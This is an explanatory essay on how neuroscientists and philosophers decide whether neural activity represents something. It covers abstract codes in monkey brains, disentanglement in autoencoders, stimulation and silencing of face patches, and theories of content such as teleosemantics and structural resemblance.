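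Four images under two sets of rules make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Just before an image appeared, ordinary linear readouts could decode most of these groupings from each brain area, but very few passed the cross-condition test. The context (the set of rules in force) and the previous trial's outcome (rewarded or not) both passed in all three areas. The previous action passed in the two prefrontal areas but failed in the hippocampus, even though a readout trained on all the conditions could decode it there.

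The difference was clearest after the image appeared. An ordinary readout of context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was right about 90% of the time, while cross-condition accuracy was at chance.

The contrast was even sharper in an artificial network trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. Ordinary readouts of its last hidden layer could decode all 35 groupings of the digits almost perfectly, but only the two groupings it had learned to report passed the cross-condition test.

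The brain areas fell between complete separation and random mixing. Many other groupings could be read out alongside the features that passed the test, more than a perfectly disentangled code with the same cross-condition accuracy would have allowed. Bernardi and colleagues describe this geometry as a distorted version of a disentangled one, which keeps most of the benefits of both separation and mixing.

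They also found that cross-condition accuracy for context was lower on error trials than on correct trials, by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding did not fall significantly, and the researchers take this contrast as evidence that the format matters to behaviour. But the estimated falls in ordinary decoding were 5 to 7 points, with much wider margins of error. The data therefore link the abstract format to performance but don't show that ordinary decoding was unaffected.

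Later studies have found similar geometries elsewhere. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, a readout from monkey prefrontal cortex of whether two numbers were the same or different also worked for new pairs of numbers. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from people who chased virtual prey with a joystick (*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*). Single neurons responded to mixtures of gaze direction and the positions of the player, the prey and a predator.

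### Disentangled codes and new combinations

Many machine-learning researchers hoped that disentangled codes would help networks handle new combinations of familiar features. For example, if a network coded shape and position separately and had seen squares on the left and hearts on the right, it should also handle a square on the right.

Montero and colleagues tested this in 2021 with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Some versions were also trained to put each feature in a separate unit. The images showed simple shapes that varied in features such as size, position and orientation. In the easiest test, the researchers divided each of five features into three ranges and left one of the 243 combinations out of training. In a harder test, they left out every square on the right-hand side, and in the hardest, they left out every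 shape on that side.

All the networks passed the easiest test and failed the other two, however disentangled their codes were. When the task was to rebuild a square on the right, the more entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there. The researchers also trained a decoder that received the true value of each feature, which amounts to a perfectly disentangled code, and it failed as well.

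That left open whether the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the picture, had a problem of its own. To find out, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, trained networks to combine one feature from one picture with the remaining features from another. This produced highly disentangled codes for familiar combinations. When the networks failed on new combinations, their encoders had also put those combinations in the wrong place, often among the codes for familiar ones. A code that looks disentangled on the training pictures may therefore not be disentangled on other pictures.

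These experiments used small networks and artificial pictures, so they are weak evidence about how well today's much larger models generalise. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) noted that this work and a similar study had considered only variational autoencoders that code each feature as a single number, and asked whether vector codes would do better. According to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), later studies found that even codes with the right structure are not enough, because networks can memorise examples or exploit shortcuts. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation unclear, and points to failures when features interact. The original finding that disentanglement is not sufficient has held up, but disentanglement may still help in combination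 with something else.

### Whether an entangled pattern represents any one feature

One might deny that a population represents either identity or pose if its responses to the two are mixed. In the code (0.6f − 0.8p, 0.8f + 0.6p), neither unit is specific to identity, and changing the activity of either one alters both features. It may seem more accurate to say that the pattern represents a face in a pose, and that the experimenter has imposed the division into two features. The information the pattern carries is not enough to decide between these descriptions. Baker and colleagues point out that, if carrying information were enough for representation, a single V1 neuron could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture all at once.

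The argument assumes that the part of a pattern that represents identity must be a particular set of units, but a later neuron can take a weighted sum. With the weights (0.6, 0.8), its input varies with identity but not with pose, as if it were connected to a dedicated identity unit in the code (f, p). Linear readers can get the same information from both codes, with the same amount of noise, so it would be strange if only one of them could represent identity. Requiring dedicated units would also exclude much of the brain, because Bernardi and colleagues, like many others, rarely found neurons that responded to only one feature.

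This reply works for mixed selectivity and for overlapping directions, though with some noise. It is weaker for superposition, where a linear readout inevitably picks up interference from some other features and is reliable only while few of them are active. For tangled manifolds, it works only with a nonlinear readout.

The reply also makes representation depend on a reader, and it matters whether that reader must actually exist. If a possible readout were enough, the digit network would represent all 35 groupings of the digits, including arbitrary ones such as 1, 2, 4 and 7 against the rest. The cross-condition test excludes the arbitrary groupings, but it would also exclude the context signal in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared, even though a neuron with experience of all eight conditions could have read that signal. Neither test measures the weights that later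 neurons have.

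## Whether the rest of the brain uses the information

Pohl and colleagues add a condition called functionality to sensitivity, specificity and invariance. If a response represents a feature, later processes that rely on information about the feature must get it from that response. In their apple example, the participant must use the response to decide whether to eat the apple.

The condition is causal, so the most direct tests change the activity and measure the effects. Baker and colleagues trace the usual standard to Parker and Newsome. By that standard, altering the activity should change an animal's perceptual judgements, and preventing it should make them worse.

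### Why predicting behaviour is not enough

Suppose a monkey sees pictures, half of which show a face, and reports whether each one does. Area A signals "face" or "no face", is wrong 10% of the time, and determines the monkey's answer. Area B gets its own copy of the visual input and makes its own errors, also 10% of the time, but doesn't influence the answer. Area C receives a copy of the answer after the monkey has chosen it.

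| Area | Matches the picture | Matches the answer | Matches the answer when the answer is wrong | Effect of silencing the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 100% | Answers change |
| B | 90% | 82% | 10% | None |
| C | 90% | 100% | 100% | None |

A decoder can detect faces equally well from all three areas. B's activity also predicts the monkey's answer on 82% of trials, because the picture causes both. Pohl and colleagues warn about areas like B, into which activity merely spills over, and areas like C, which monitor the animal's own behaviour.

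Looking only at face trials holds the picture constant, and B's activity then has no relation to the answer. Bradley and colleagues used this kind of control in the motion-sensitive middle temporal area (MT). They showed monkeys a picture of a transparent rotating cylinder, which people and monkeys see turning first one way and then the other although nothing on the screen has changed. Activity in MT predicted which direction the monkeys reported, and a change in the stimulus could not have caused both.

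This control doesn't separate A from C, because both match the answer on every trial. Timing may help, since C becomes active only after the choice. But Baker and colleagues caution that inferring causes from delays is unreliable in a system with dynamics as complex as the brain's.

Some researchers measure intersection information, the information that the stimulus, the neural response and the behaviour all have in common. Measuring a response's information about the stimulus and about the behaviour separately can be misleading. Suppose a monkey sees one of two equally likely pictures and presses the left or right button at random. One neuron tracks the picture and another tracks the choice of button. Together they carry 1 bit about the picture and 1 bit about the behaviour, so a researcher who measured these quantities separately might conclude that the monkey uses the first neuron. But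 the behaviour is independent of the picture, so the intersection information is 0.

In the table, areas A and C both have an intersection information of about 0.53 bits. Any measure that depends only on s, r and b must give them the same value, because their activity is identical on every trial. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of observation can rule out that unrecorded activity explains the relationship.

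Correlations with behaviour can still narrow down which decodable information the brain might use. Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) used fMRI to find where in the human brain a classifier could decode an object's category. They then tested whether distance from the classifier's boundary predicted people's categorisation behaviour, as Carlson and Ritchie had found. Category information was decodable throughout the visual system, but only some of it predicted behaviour, most strongly towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex. This is good evidence that decoding accuracy overstates how much information guides a task. It is weaker evidence about any particular area, because fMRI may miss the signals that matter there, and activity in an area like B could predict behaviour just because some pictures are harder for every part of the visual system.

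### Stimulating motion and face cells

Experiments in MT were an early model for causal tests. Neurons with similar preferred directions lie close together there, so a small current excites many neurons that prefer, say, upward motion. Salzman and colleagues applied such currents while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. A general disturbance would have made the reports worse without favouring that direction. Chemical lesions of MT also impair motion perception, so MT passes both of Parker and Newsome's tests.

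Afraz, Kiani and Esteky applied the method to faces in 2006. Monkeys decided whether noisy pictures showed a face or something else while the researchers stimulated small clusters of neurons in IT. Stimulating face-selective sites biased the monkeys towards answering "face", and the bias was larger at more selective sites. Even so, Afraz later wrote that most of the evidence for a causal role of face neurons was only correlational, in an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *How to break the cortical face perception network*.

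In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (2017), Moeller, Crapse and colleagues tested whether stimulation also affects perception of individual faces. Two monkeys saw two faces in sequence and reported whether they showed the same person. Electrically stimulating a face patch made the monkeys more likely to report that two identical faces were different, and the effect depended on stimulating the centre of the patch.

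This effect is less informative than the one in MT, because the stimulated monkeys did not report seeing a particular person. An electrode excites neighbouring cells together. If neighbours in a face patch all prefer faces but have preferred axes that point in many directions, the current could bias later stages towards detecting a face without biasing them towards any particular person's face. That would explain why Afraz and colleagues could bias a decision about category, while Moeller and colleagues distorted the perceived identity of faces without controlling it.

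The effects were also less specific to faces than one might expect. Moeller and colleagues found that stimulation did not change the perception of many objects, but it did change the perception of apples, whose shape is compatible with a face, and of cartoon houses. It even changed the perception of some objects that do not normally activate the stimulated patch.

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brain to locate the source of epileptic seizures. With the patient's consent, researchers can stimulate the brain through the same electrodes and ask what the patient sees. In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception* (2012), Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues used brain scans and recordings to find face-selective sites on one patient's right fusiform gyrus. When they stimulated two of these sites, faces looked distorted to him, but objects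 looked normal. Faces also looked normal during sham stimulation and when the researchers stimulated a nearby pair of electrodes that were not face-selective.

But Parvizi and colleagues found no significant impairment when the patient named photographs of famous people during stimulation. The stimulated activity therefore affects how a face looks, but may not be essential for recognising whose it is. (Other face-selective areas, or the same area in the other hemisphere, may have supplied enough information for the task.)

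A result from a single patient could be due to chance. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports stimulation of 52 fusiform sites, 24 of them face-selective, in several patients. Patients reported distorted faces only during stimulation of face-selective sites, but stimulating some of those sites produced no distortion. The researchers call these reports anecdotal because limited equipment and clinical time prevented them from running the controlled tests possible with monkeys. A site without an effect might carry information about faces that the rest of the brain doesn't use, or the current might have been too weak or in the wrong place to change what the patient saw.

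Experimenters can decode objects other than faces from activity in face-selective regions, but researchers have long disputed whether the brain uses that information. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, investigated this by stimulating face-selective sites in one patient. He saw illusory faces on the objects in front of him, but the objects did not seem to change. Stimulating a site that responded to colour made him see rainbows. Schalk and colleagues therefore doubt that all the information scientists can decode is causally relevant to behaviour.

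Their result conflicts with Moeller's unless the objects, the site or the species account for the difference. In either case, a patient's report that a box looks normal is only coarse evidence. A small effect on the ability to tell boxes apart could go unnoticed in a conversation but still show up over thousands of a monkey's choices.

### Silencing a face patch

Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, instead temporarily silenced a face patch called ML. About half of the neurons in ML are sensitive to coarse patterns of contrast in faces, such as a bright forehead above darker eyes. Computer programs can use such patterns to find faces, so the researchers expected ML to matter for detection.

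The researchers trained two macaques to search a cluttered touchscreen. Each display contained 24 objects, and the monkey had three seconds to touch the one target. The colour of a disc at the start of the trial indicated whether to look for a human face, a monkey's body or a shoe. To vary the difficulty, they blended the objects into the background at ten levels of visibility. They also changed the size and tilt of the faces so that simple cues, such as a fixed outline, would not help much.

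The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons for several hours, into ML on one side of the brain. They used a tracer visible in scans to check where the drug had gone. On average, the drug covered 44% of ML, and 76% of the injected volume lay inside the patch.

Over 11 sessions, face detection fell by about 11%. The visibility that the monkeys needed to find half of the faces rose from 0.37 to 0.45. At a visibility of 0.85, they performed as they normally would at 0.49. The slight drop in performance on bodies and shoes was not statistically significant, and performance on faces returned to normal after the drug wore off. Ten injections into nearby tissue had no significant effect, so the surgery and the drug's general effects are unlikely to explain the drop in face detection.

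Sadagopan and colleagues regard their estimate of an 11% drop as a lower bound. They silenced less than half of one patch out of the 12 in the two temporal lobes, and the monkeys could move their eyes to bring a face into the part of the visual field that the other hemisphere handles best. The deficit also shrank by about one percentage point per session, as if the monkeys were learning to rely on other cues or on the intact hemisphere.

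This experiment provides better evidence of normal use than stimulation does, because removing activity shows that the animal was relying on it. But it is less informative about content, because muscimol removes everything the patch contributed, including any information about pose, lighting or position. We therefore can't tell from the result which part of the activity the monkeys needed.

### Two models of the same region

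In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish a lowercase "representation", which is any encoding of the stimulus, from a capital-R "Representation", which is information that the system reads out and uses. If an experimenter can decode houses and chairs from the activity of face-selective neurons, the activity is a lowercase representation of them, but it is a capital-R Representation only if it contributes to recognising houses and chairs.

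Prince and colleagues argue that the standard methods for comparing brains with artificial networks measure only lowercase representation. To illustrate this, they built two models of one person's FFA. Both predicted the region's average fMRI response to a picture from a weighted sum of the activations of the 4,096 units in the same layer of AlexNet. The first model allowed positive and negative weights. The second allowed only positive weights, and its fitting procedure favoured setting most of them to zero.

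The two models predicted the FFA's responses to 1,000 new pictures about equally well, so their accuracy gave little reason to prefer either as an account of the region.

The researchers then found the 41 units with the largest weights in each model, about 1% of the layer. They switched off one set at a time in AlexNet and measured how much worse the network became at recognising each of 1,000 categories. Switching off units with the same function should have impaired the same categories, but the correlation between the two sets of deficits was only 0.149. Units from the second model mattered for several categories whose photographs often contain faces, such as trombones and balance beams, while units from the first mattered more for container ships and poles.

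Predicting a region's activity well therefore doesn't show what the region does for the rest of the system. The second model's pattern is also closer to what one would expect from damage to the FFA, which supports the researchers' suggestion that sparse, positive weights match units with brain regions better. They point out that AlexNet's units pass on only positive signals, so a model that relies on negative weights may describe the layer in a way that doesn't reflect how the network's later stages use it.

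The researchers damaged AlexNet, so the test is a limited guide to the brain. Nobody knows how well the person whose FFA they modelled would recognise trombones without that region. Some of the disagreement could also arise because the researchers removed the units with the largest weights. When many units carry similar information, the first method spreads the weight among them, so its top 41 units may be a poor summary of the model. The low correlation shows that the two lists of units have different functions, but not that the two complete models do.

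### From an effect to a representation

If an intervention on a face patch changes what an animal does with faces, the patch may represent faces, but the effect may also have other explanations.

Electrical stimulation can create population states that never occur naturally. In Chang and Tsao's model, 205 cells code 50 numbers about a face, so apart from noise, the states that faces evoke occupy at most a 50-dimensional surface in a 205-dimensional space. An electrode that excites a cluster of neighbouring cells will almost certainly push the state off that surface. How later stages respond to a state they have never received may reveal little about how they respond to ordinary ones. For example, if one of Moeller's objects doesn't normally activate a patch, the brain is unlikely to perceive that object through activity there, although adding activity can still interfere with perception.

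The shift in MT is more convincing because it matched the content that researchers had already inferred from recordings. It would be a strange coincidence if stimulating neurons that respond to upward motion produced reports of upward motion for an unrelated reason. Such matches also help distinguish areas with different roles in the same task. For example, stimulating the lateral intraparietal area changes how quickly an animal reports a direction of motion, which Pohl and colleagues take as a sign that this area represents the strength of the evidence.

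Silencing an area can also disrupt the areas it sends signals to, so a behavior may fail even if it doesn't require the silenced area. In 2015, Otchy and colleagues temporarily inactivated a region called Nif in songbirds, which disrupted the birds' learned songs. After permanent lesions of Nif, however, the songs recovered on their own within days. The researchers found that suddenly silencing Nif disrupts HVC, a region that receives signals from Nif and controls song. Once HVC's activity returned to normal, it could control song without Nif. Rats similarly lost a learned movement when the researchers silenced motor cortex, but regained it after permanent damage there.

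Face patches are also closely connected. In *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit*, injecting muscimol into one or two patches changed responses in other patches and in the amygdala. In *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, stimulating any of four face-selective regions in one patient reduced face selectivity at distant sites, including sites in the other hemisphere. Sadagopan's control injections rule out damage from drug that leaked into neighbouring tissue, but not effects that travel along ML's own connections.

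Distant effects can be consistent with use, however. If later patches respond poorly because they no longer receive information about faces from ML, they were using that information. The songbird problem arises only if the later area gets its information about faces elsewhere but needs some background input from ML to work at all. Permanent damage helps distinguish these possibilities. Some people with damage to the fusiform region never regain normal face recognition, which would be surprising if the region merely kept other areas working. This evidence comes from a different species and a different region, and human lesions are seldom confined to one area.

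Even a clean effect shows only that the activity is involved. Silencing both retinas would abolish face detection, and later stages do get their information about faces from the retina. The retina would therefore represent faces if use were the only condition. Silencing it would also abolish the detection of shoes, so Sadagopan's comparison with other targets helps exclude cases like this, but a specific effect still leaves several roles open. Baker, Lansdell and Kording note that activity could be a mere relay in behaviour towards some object, or could represent something broader or narrower than that object.

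The middle face patch may help to guide gaze as well as to detect faces. *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* reports that after muscimol was injected into that patch, two monkeys looked longer at the eye on the same side as the injection, by 1.4 seconds in one monkey and 1.0 in the other. Sadagopan and colleagues did not track eye movements, so a change in where they looked could have contributed to the monkeys' failures to find faces, but only if it affected searches for faces more than searches for bodies or shoes.

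Baker, Lansdell and Kording try to narrow the role by requiring exclusivity. In their view, if either of two parallel populations is sufficient for a behaviour, neither is *the* representation behind it. This is a reasonable warning against attributing a behaviour entirely to the area being recorded, but it seems too strong as a condition on representing anything at all. A traveller with two copies of a map can lose one and still arrive, but both copies show the route. A brain that keeps information about faces in both hemispheres might likewise represent them twice, and silencing either side might then have little effect.

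### Information that is readable but unused

Suppose a linear readout can extract information about houses from a brain region, but silencing the region doesn't affect anything the animal does with houses. Does the region represent houses?

Those who say no usually want representations to explain behaviour. A state that makes no difference to what the animal does cannot explain why it walked towards a house or mistook a shed for one. Counting everything readable as a representation would also include arbitrary groupings, like those of the digit network. Prince and colleagues add that researchers are supposed to discover how the system works, not list what an outsider could extract from it.

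There are reasonable arguments that neural activity can represent something without currently affecting behaviour. Someone may memorise a telephone number and never dial it. Baker and colleagues describe similar cases in which activity in prefrontal cortex holds information that turns out not to matter for any action, and they allow that influence on a memory system counts as use. And if representation required a present effect on behaviour, a rat in a maze would start to represent the texture of the walls only when it needed to climb out, even if nothing in its visual areas changed.

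Engineers also have practical reasons not to require that the rest of the brain use the information. A brain–computer interface translates neural activity into commands for a device such as a robotic arm. Activity that reflects an intended movement without driving any muscle is ideal, and the engineer only needs to decode it. But Baker and colleagues note that experiments with macaques suggest the patterns that work well for these interfaces are largely ones the brain already produces routinely, presumably because they have effects elsewhere in the brain.

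Much of the disagreement is about what "unused" means. People don't use a memorized telephone number on most days, but their brains can retrieve it and act on it. That seems enough for representation, just as a map in a drawer is still a map. But if a pattern of activity carries information about houses that no later stage of processing has the connections to extract for any task, only the experimenter's decoder can read it. Calling that information a representation for the brain adds nothing to saying that it is there.

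Experiments rarely distinguish these cases. When silencing a region has no effect, the animal may be getting the same information from elsewhere, or the task may not require it. A researcher could train the animal on a new task that depends on the information and then silence the region again. If performance fell sharply, some later stage would clearly be using the region's information, but the training might have created that connection.

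## What a pattern is about, and how it can be wrong

On the simplest theory of content, a pattern of neural activity is about whatever reliably causes it. This theory has trouble explaining mistakes such as seeing a face in an electrical outlet (pareidolia). If outlets reliably evoke the same pattern as faces, the theory implies that the pattern is about "a face or an outlet", so it is never mistaken. The same applies to masks, clocks and the fronts of cars, because anything that reliably evokes the pattern becomes part of what it represents.

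Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or". Counting only causes present in good viewing conditions doesn't solve it, because some outlets look like faces even in excellent light. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor proposed that one cause depends on the other. Outlets evoke the pattern only because faces do, whereas a brain that stopped responding to outlets could still respond to faces. But both may evoke the pattern through the same layout of two dark spots above a third. In that case neither depends on the other, and the layout is the best candidate for the content.

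### The face, its image or its measurements

A face reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and earlier visual areas respond to the image before the face patch does. Even if the patch never responded to outlets, its pattern of activity could be about the face, the light, the retinal image, the activity in earlier areas, or a set of shape measurements.

Choosing the link in the causal chain about which the pattern carries the most information can't single out the face as what the pattern represents. The patch's activity depends on the face only through the retinal image, so by the data processing inequality it carries at least as much information about the image as about the face.

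In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack describes how this difficulty arises in experiments. A picture of a landscape on a monitor activates V1, but researchers can't tell from that alone whether V1 detects scenes, edges or "images on computer screens". They have had a long dispute of this kind about the FFA. Gauthier and colleagues found in 1999 that it also responded when car experts looked at cars and bird-watchers looked at birds. Nearly everyone is an expert on faces, so the region might respond to objects of expertise in general. Researchers can separate such features by showing one without the other, or by fitting a statistical model that estimates what each contributes. As Poldrack points out, the model can compare only the features that researchers include in it.

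That method can't distinguish "face" from "looks like a face". An experimenter would have to test the patch with something that looks like a face but isn't one, such as an electrical outlet. If the patch responds, the response could be a mistaken signal for "face" or a correct signal for "looks like a face". The recording is the same either way, so something other than the response must determine which description is right.

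### What the response was selected to indicate

One way to determine what a pattern is about is to look at the history of the mechanism that produces it. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Karen Neander both based content on function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. The same reasoning can be applied to a face patch.

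1. Activity in the patch has usually gone along with the presence of faces.
2. Natural selection or learning preserved the patch's wiring because of that connection with faces.
3. A mechanism has the function of doing whatever led selection or learning to preserve it.
4. So the patch has the function of indicating faces.
5. A mechanism can fail to perform its function, as a diseased heart does.

The response to the outlet is then a failure of this sort, and the patch has misrepresented the outlet.

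Dretske's earlier version, from 1981, relied on a learning period. A state got its content from the information it carried during training, and it could be in error only afterwards. Fodor objected that training has no clear end, and that an outlet would have evoked the state during training if anyone had shown one. Dretske later argued instead that learning gives a state control over behaviour because of what the state indicates, and that indicating this becomes the state's function.

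The second premise is the weak point. Suppose almost everything ancestral monkeys saw with the layout of a face was a face. Wiring that tracked faces would then have produced the same behaviour and number of offspring as wiring that tracked the layout. Selection couldn't have favoured one over the other, so "preserved because it indicated faces" and "preserved because it indicated the layout" describe the same history equally well.

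Neander replies by looking at how the mechanism works. A frog will snap at a piece of cardboard shaped like a worm. On her account, the frog's visual system has the function of responding to things with a certain size, shape and motion, and doing so helps the frog get food. The cardboard has those properties, so the frog has seen it correctly and has merely failed to get a meal. This makes the content definite, but the face patch's response to an outlet with the right layout no longer counts as an error. The patch makes an error only if it responds when the layout is absent, perhaps because of noise or injury.

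A theory based on history also implies that a perfect duplicate of a monkey, assembled by chance a moment ago, would represent nothing. Nicholas Shea softens this implication in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) by letting functions come from learning and from whatever helps an organism to persist, as well as from evolution, so the duplicate would soon acquire some. In Shea's theory, the content of a state is the condition that explains how the system performs its functions. If a monkey's brain has the function of keeping track of companions, the presence of a companion's face explains its success better than the presence of a layout does.

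### What the users of the response need

Ruth Millikan shifted attention from the mechanism that produces a state to the mechanisms that consume it, meaning the later stages that act on it. These have their own functions, such as directing the eyes or approaching a companion. Relying on the state sometimes helped them perform those functions in the past, and the state's content is the condition in the world that explains why it helped. If responding to the patch's activity helped monkeys because another animal was there, then the activity is about another animal, and it is mistaken when an outlet or a mannequin triggers it.

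On this view, a signal's content doesn't depend on how reliable the signal is. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail to signal danger. The slap would still mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms. Selection could preserve a detector that is usually wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a companion reduces a young monkey's fitness by 20 units and a needless look reduces it by 1. Looking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a companion is there exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If the chance is one in ten, nine out of ten looks are needless, but the average gain from looking is still 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 units.

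Millikan's critics complain that the theory includes too much in the content. For the monkey to benefit, its companion also had to be alive, near enough to reach and not about to attack, but no one supposes that a visual area represents all of that. Defenders usually reply that a state can represent only conditions with which it regularly varies. Activity in a face patch varies with the shape and direction of a face, but presumably not with whether its owner is about to attack. This reply narrows the content but doesn't settle exactly which conditions to exclude.

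A patch also has several consumers. One may use its activity to direct gaze and another to store a memory of who was there, and different conditions explain their successes. A supporter of the theory can accept that the activity has a different content for each consumer. Rosa Cao also counts scientists among the users. According to Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, she holds that whether a state counts as a representation depends partly on the explanatory context and on how scientists use the state, although she also sets conditions that the activity must meet.

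### Resemblance between patterns and things

A map of Tokyo is about Tokyo partly because the layout of the marks on it matches the layout of the city. Structural theories apply this idea to the brain. Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* adopts a widely used definition from Paweł Gładziejewski, which sets four conditions. First, the parts of the representation must be related to each other in ways that match how the parts of the thing represented are related. Second, this match must guide action, so that a better match makes success more likely. Third, the match must be able to guide action even when the thing is absent, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip to Tokyo. Fourth, the user of the representation must be able to discover errors.

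Population states in face patches seem to offer such a match. If the axis code is right, then **r** = S**f** + **c₀**, and equal steps through the space of faces produce equal steps through the space of activity. A pattern's position among other patterns therefore corresponds to a face's position among other faces. When an electrical outlet evokes a pattern, the pattern's content might be "a face with widely spaced eyes and a small round mouth", which is false and fairly specific.

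Poldrack gives a general argument that brains must contain structure of this kind. He uses a grey-scale photograph of his cat, 1,434 by 1,076 pixels with 256 levels of grey. There are more possible images of that size than atoms in the universe, so no system could learn a separate response to each one. A system that recognises cats in new pictures must exploit regularities in the world, and Poldrack concludes that its internal states have to reflect them. This is a strong argument that the states depend on those regularities, but it doesn't establish how closely the states must resemble what they are about.

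Facchin argues that nobody has observed a structural representation in neural activity. Single responses don't divide into parts that could match the parts of anything. Maps on the surface of the cortex do seem to match something, since neighbouring patches of the touch-sensitive cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the body. But the layout doesn't seem to guide action. In 2016 Hartmann and colleagues fitted rats with infrared sensors and connected them to the touch-sensitive cortex, sometimes in an order that matched the body map and sometimes not. All the rats learned to use the sensors well, although those whose connections matched the map learned faster. In the motor cortex, sites that control more than one limb become more common as movement matures, so the map becomes less like a body while performance improves.

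Facchin grants that the spaces of activity researchers build from many recordings match the arrangement of the stimuli, but he denies that these spaces are in the head. A map of Tokyo has all its streets on the paper at once, but a population of neurons can be in only one state at a time. Shea defines a structural representation as a collection of representations whose relations stand for relations in the world. Facchin answers that a collection spread out over time is an abstract object, and that abstract objects cannot be working parts of a mechanism.

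This argument is persuasive about cortical maps but less so about spaces of activity. A gear lever is also in only one position at a time, yet the arrangement of its positions matters to the driver. When similar faces evoke nearby states, what the animal learns about one face carries over to the others, which wouldn't happen if each face had its own random pattern. The arrangement therefore affects behaviour, through connections that all exist at once. Facchin also allows that a state might get its content from its place in such an arrangement, which is enough for a theory of content.

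A worse problem for structural theories is that the same states can resemble many things. States in a face patch are arranged like faces, but also like masks, photographs, lists of measurements and the states in another monkey's face patch. Resemblance alone doesn't determine that the states are about faces. Facchin notes that Shea adds a requirement about function for this reason. So resemblance can explain why a pattern is about a face with particular proportions only if something else makes it about faces.

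### Whether content is a fact about the brain

According to Richmond, Frances Egan thinks the scientific theory describes what the brain does without mentioning representation. Talk of content is a "gloss" that helps people communicate and connects the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. For a cell in a face patch, the theory would be that its firing rate is a weighted sum of certain quantities. Calling those quantities facial features would be the gloss, and it would show why the sum matters for explaining face recognition.

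Critics object that if the gloss is only a convenience, Egan seems to agree with those who think there are no neural representations. If instead a state has to meet substantial conditions to deserve the gloss, they argue, those conditions look like an ordinary definition of representation, and the old disputes about how to define it return.

Richmond tries to avoid this problem by refusing to define representation. He asks instead what the concept allows scientists to do. An engineer who found a computer on a beach and wanted to work out how it operates would think of its electrical states as ones and zeros and its circuits as logical operations, using logic as a model of the wiring. Historians have done the same with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon. They use the uneven motion of the moon to explain a pin that slides in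 a slot. Similarly, neuroscientists who say that the FFA represents faces use a relation in the world, between the visible features of objects and whether those objects are faces, as a model of what happens in the brain.

Such a model is wrong whenever someone sees a face in an outlet. Richmond compares these cases with crystals that mineralogists call imperfect because they depart from the ideal form. Likewise, saying that the brain misrepresents the outlet means that it departs from the model. If the departure comes from tiredness, researchers can usually ignore it. But pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in objects, is systematic and may reveal how the face system works, so they may want a model that includes it. Richmond thinks that once they know which processes they want to explain, there is no further question about whether the content was really "face" or "face-like object".

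Some descriptions are still better than others. When a rodent is in a maze, activity in its hippocampus correlates with both its location and the direction it intends to turn. But the second correlation exists only because the animals drift towards one side before turning, so a model based on location does better. Richmond likewise treats the dispute over the FFA as a question about which tasks the region contributes to and how.

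Richmond's account fits scientific practice well, including the reluctance of neuroscientists in Favela and Machery's survey to say that a brain area misrepresents. It is less convincing about errors that matter to the person making them. Someone who apologises to a shop mannequin and then realises what it is has corrected a mistake, and no scientist had to choose a model first. Richmond could say that the correction is more behaviour to model. But a good model would then have to include a later process that overrules an earlier one, which gives researchers a reason to call the first response mistaken whatever their purposes. Richmond also accepts that evolution often makes models drawn from the environment accurate, and a defender of functions would say that this is exactly what a theory of content should mention.

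### Doubts about codes

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, attacks a narrower idea, that neurons communicate properties of the world to one another in a code. He argues that spike counts identify a property only when combined with details of the experiment that the counts don't contain. For example, an experimenter who knows that every picture shows a face can use Chang and Tsao's equation to work back from firing rates to facial features, but a clock might produce some of the same rates. Brette also objects that a code informs only those who already know what its symbols mean. The experimenter knows this, but an animal has to discover how its signals relate to the world from their relations to one another and to its own movements. His last objection is that a spike count is an average over a period the experimenter chose, while real spikes act at particular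 moments in a system full of feedback loops. *Commentary on Brette*, a proposal that the philosopher Corey Maley co-wrote, connects these criticisms with older disputes about how to explain the brain and behaviour.

The objection about missing details is strongest against single neurons. In a population, some of the activity could supply context that the rest lacks, such as whether a face is present. A later neuron also doesn't need the missing key if its connections lead to suitable actions. But accepting this reply means accepting much of Brette's argument, because the meaning then depends on what the signals do for the animal instead of on the correlation that the experimenter found.

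In *Actionability and Simulation*, Feldman (2016) goes further and describes the brain as a network of circuits that do things, not a set of areas that represent things. His example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's tap affects a receptor in the thigh muscle, the receptor sends spikes to the spinal cord, and a single connection there makes the leg kick. Saying that the spikes represent a tap adds nothing to this explanation. Feldman also argues that brains, unlike computers, do not separate stored data from the process that uses it.

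Activity in a face patch differs from the reflex because it can contribute to a glance now and a memory later, without being tied to a fixed movement. Feldman himself says that animals need internal models to simulate the results of actions before risking them, and that these models are good but not fully accurate. If a model can be more or less accurate, it can also be wrong, so his position is less opposed to representation than his slogan suggests.

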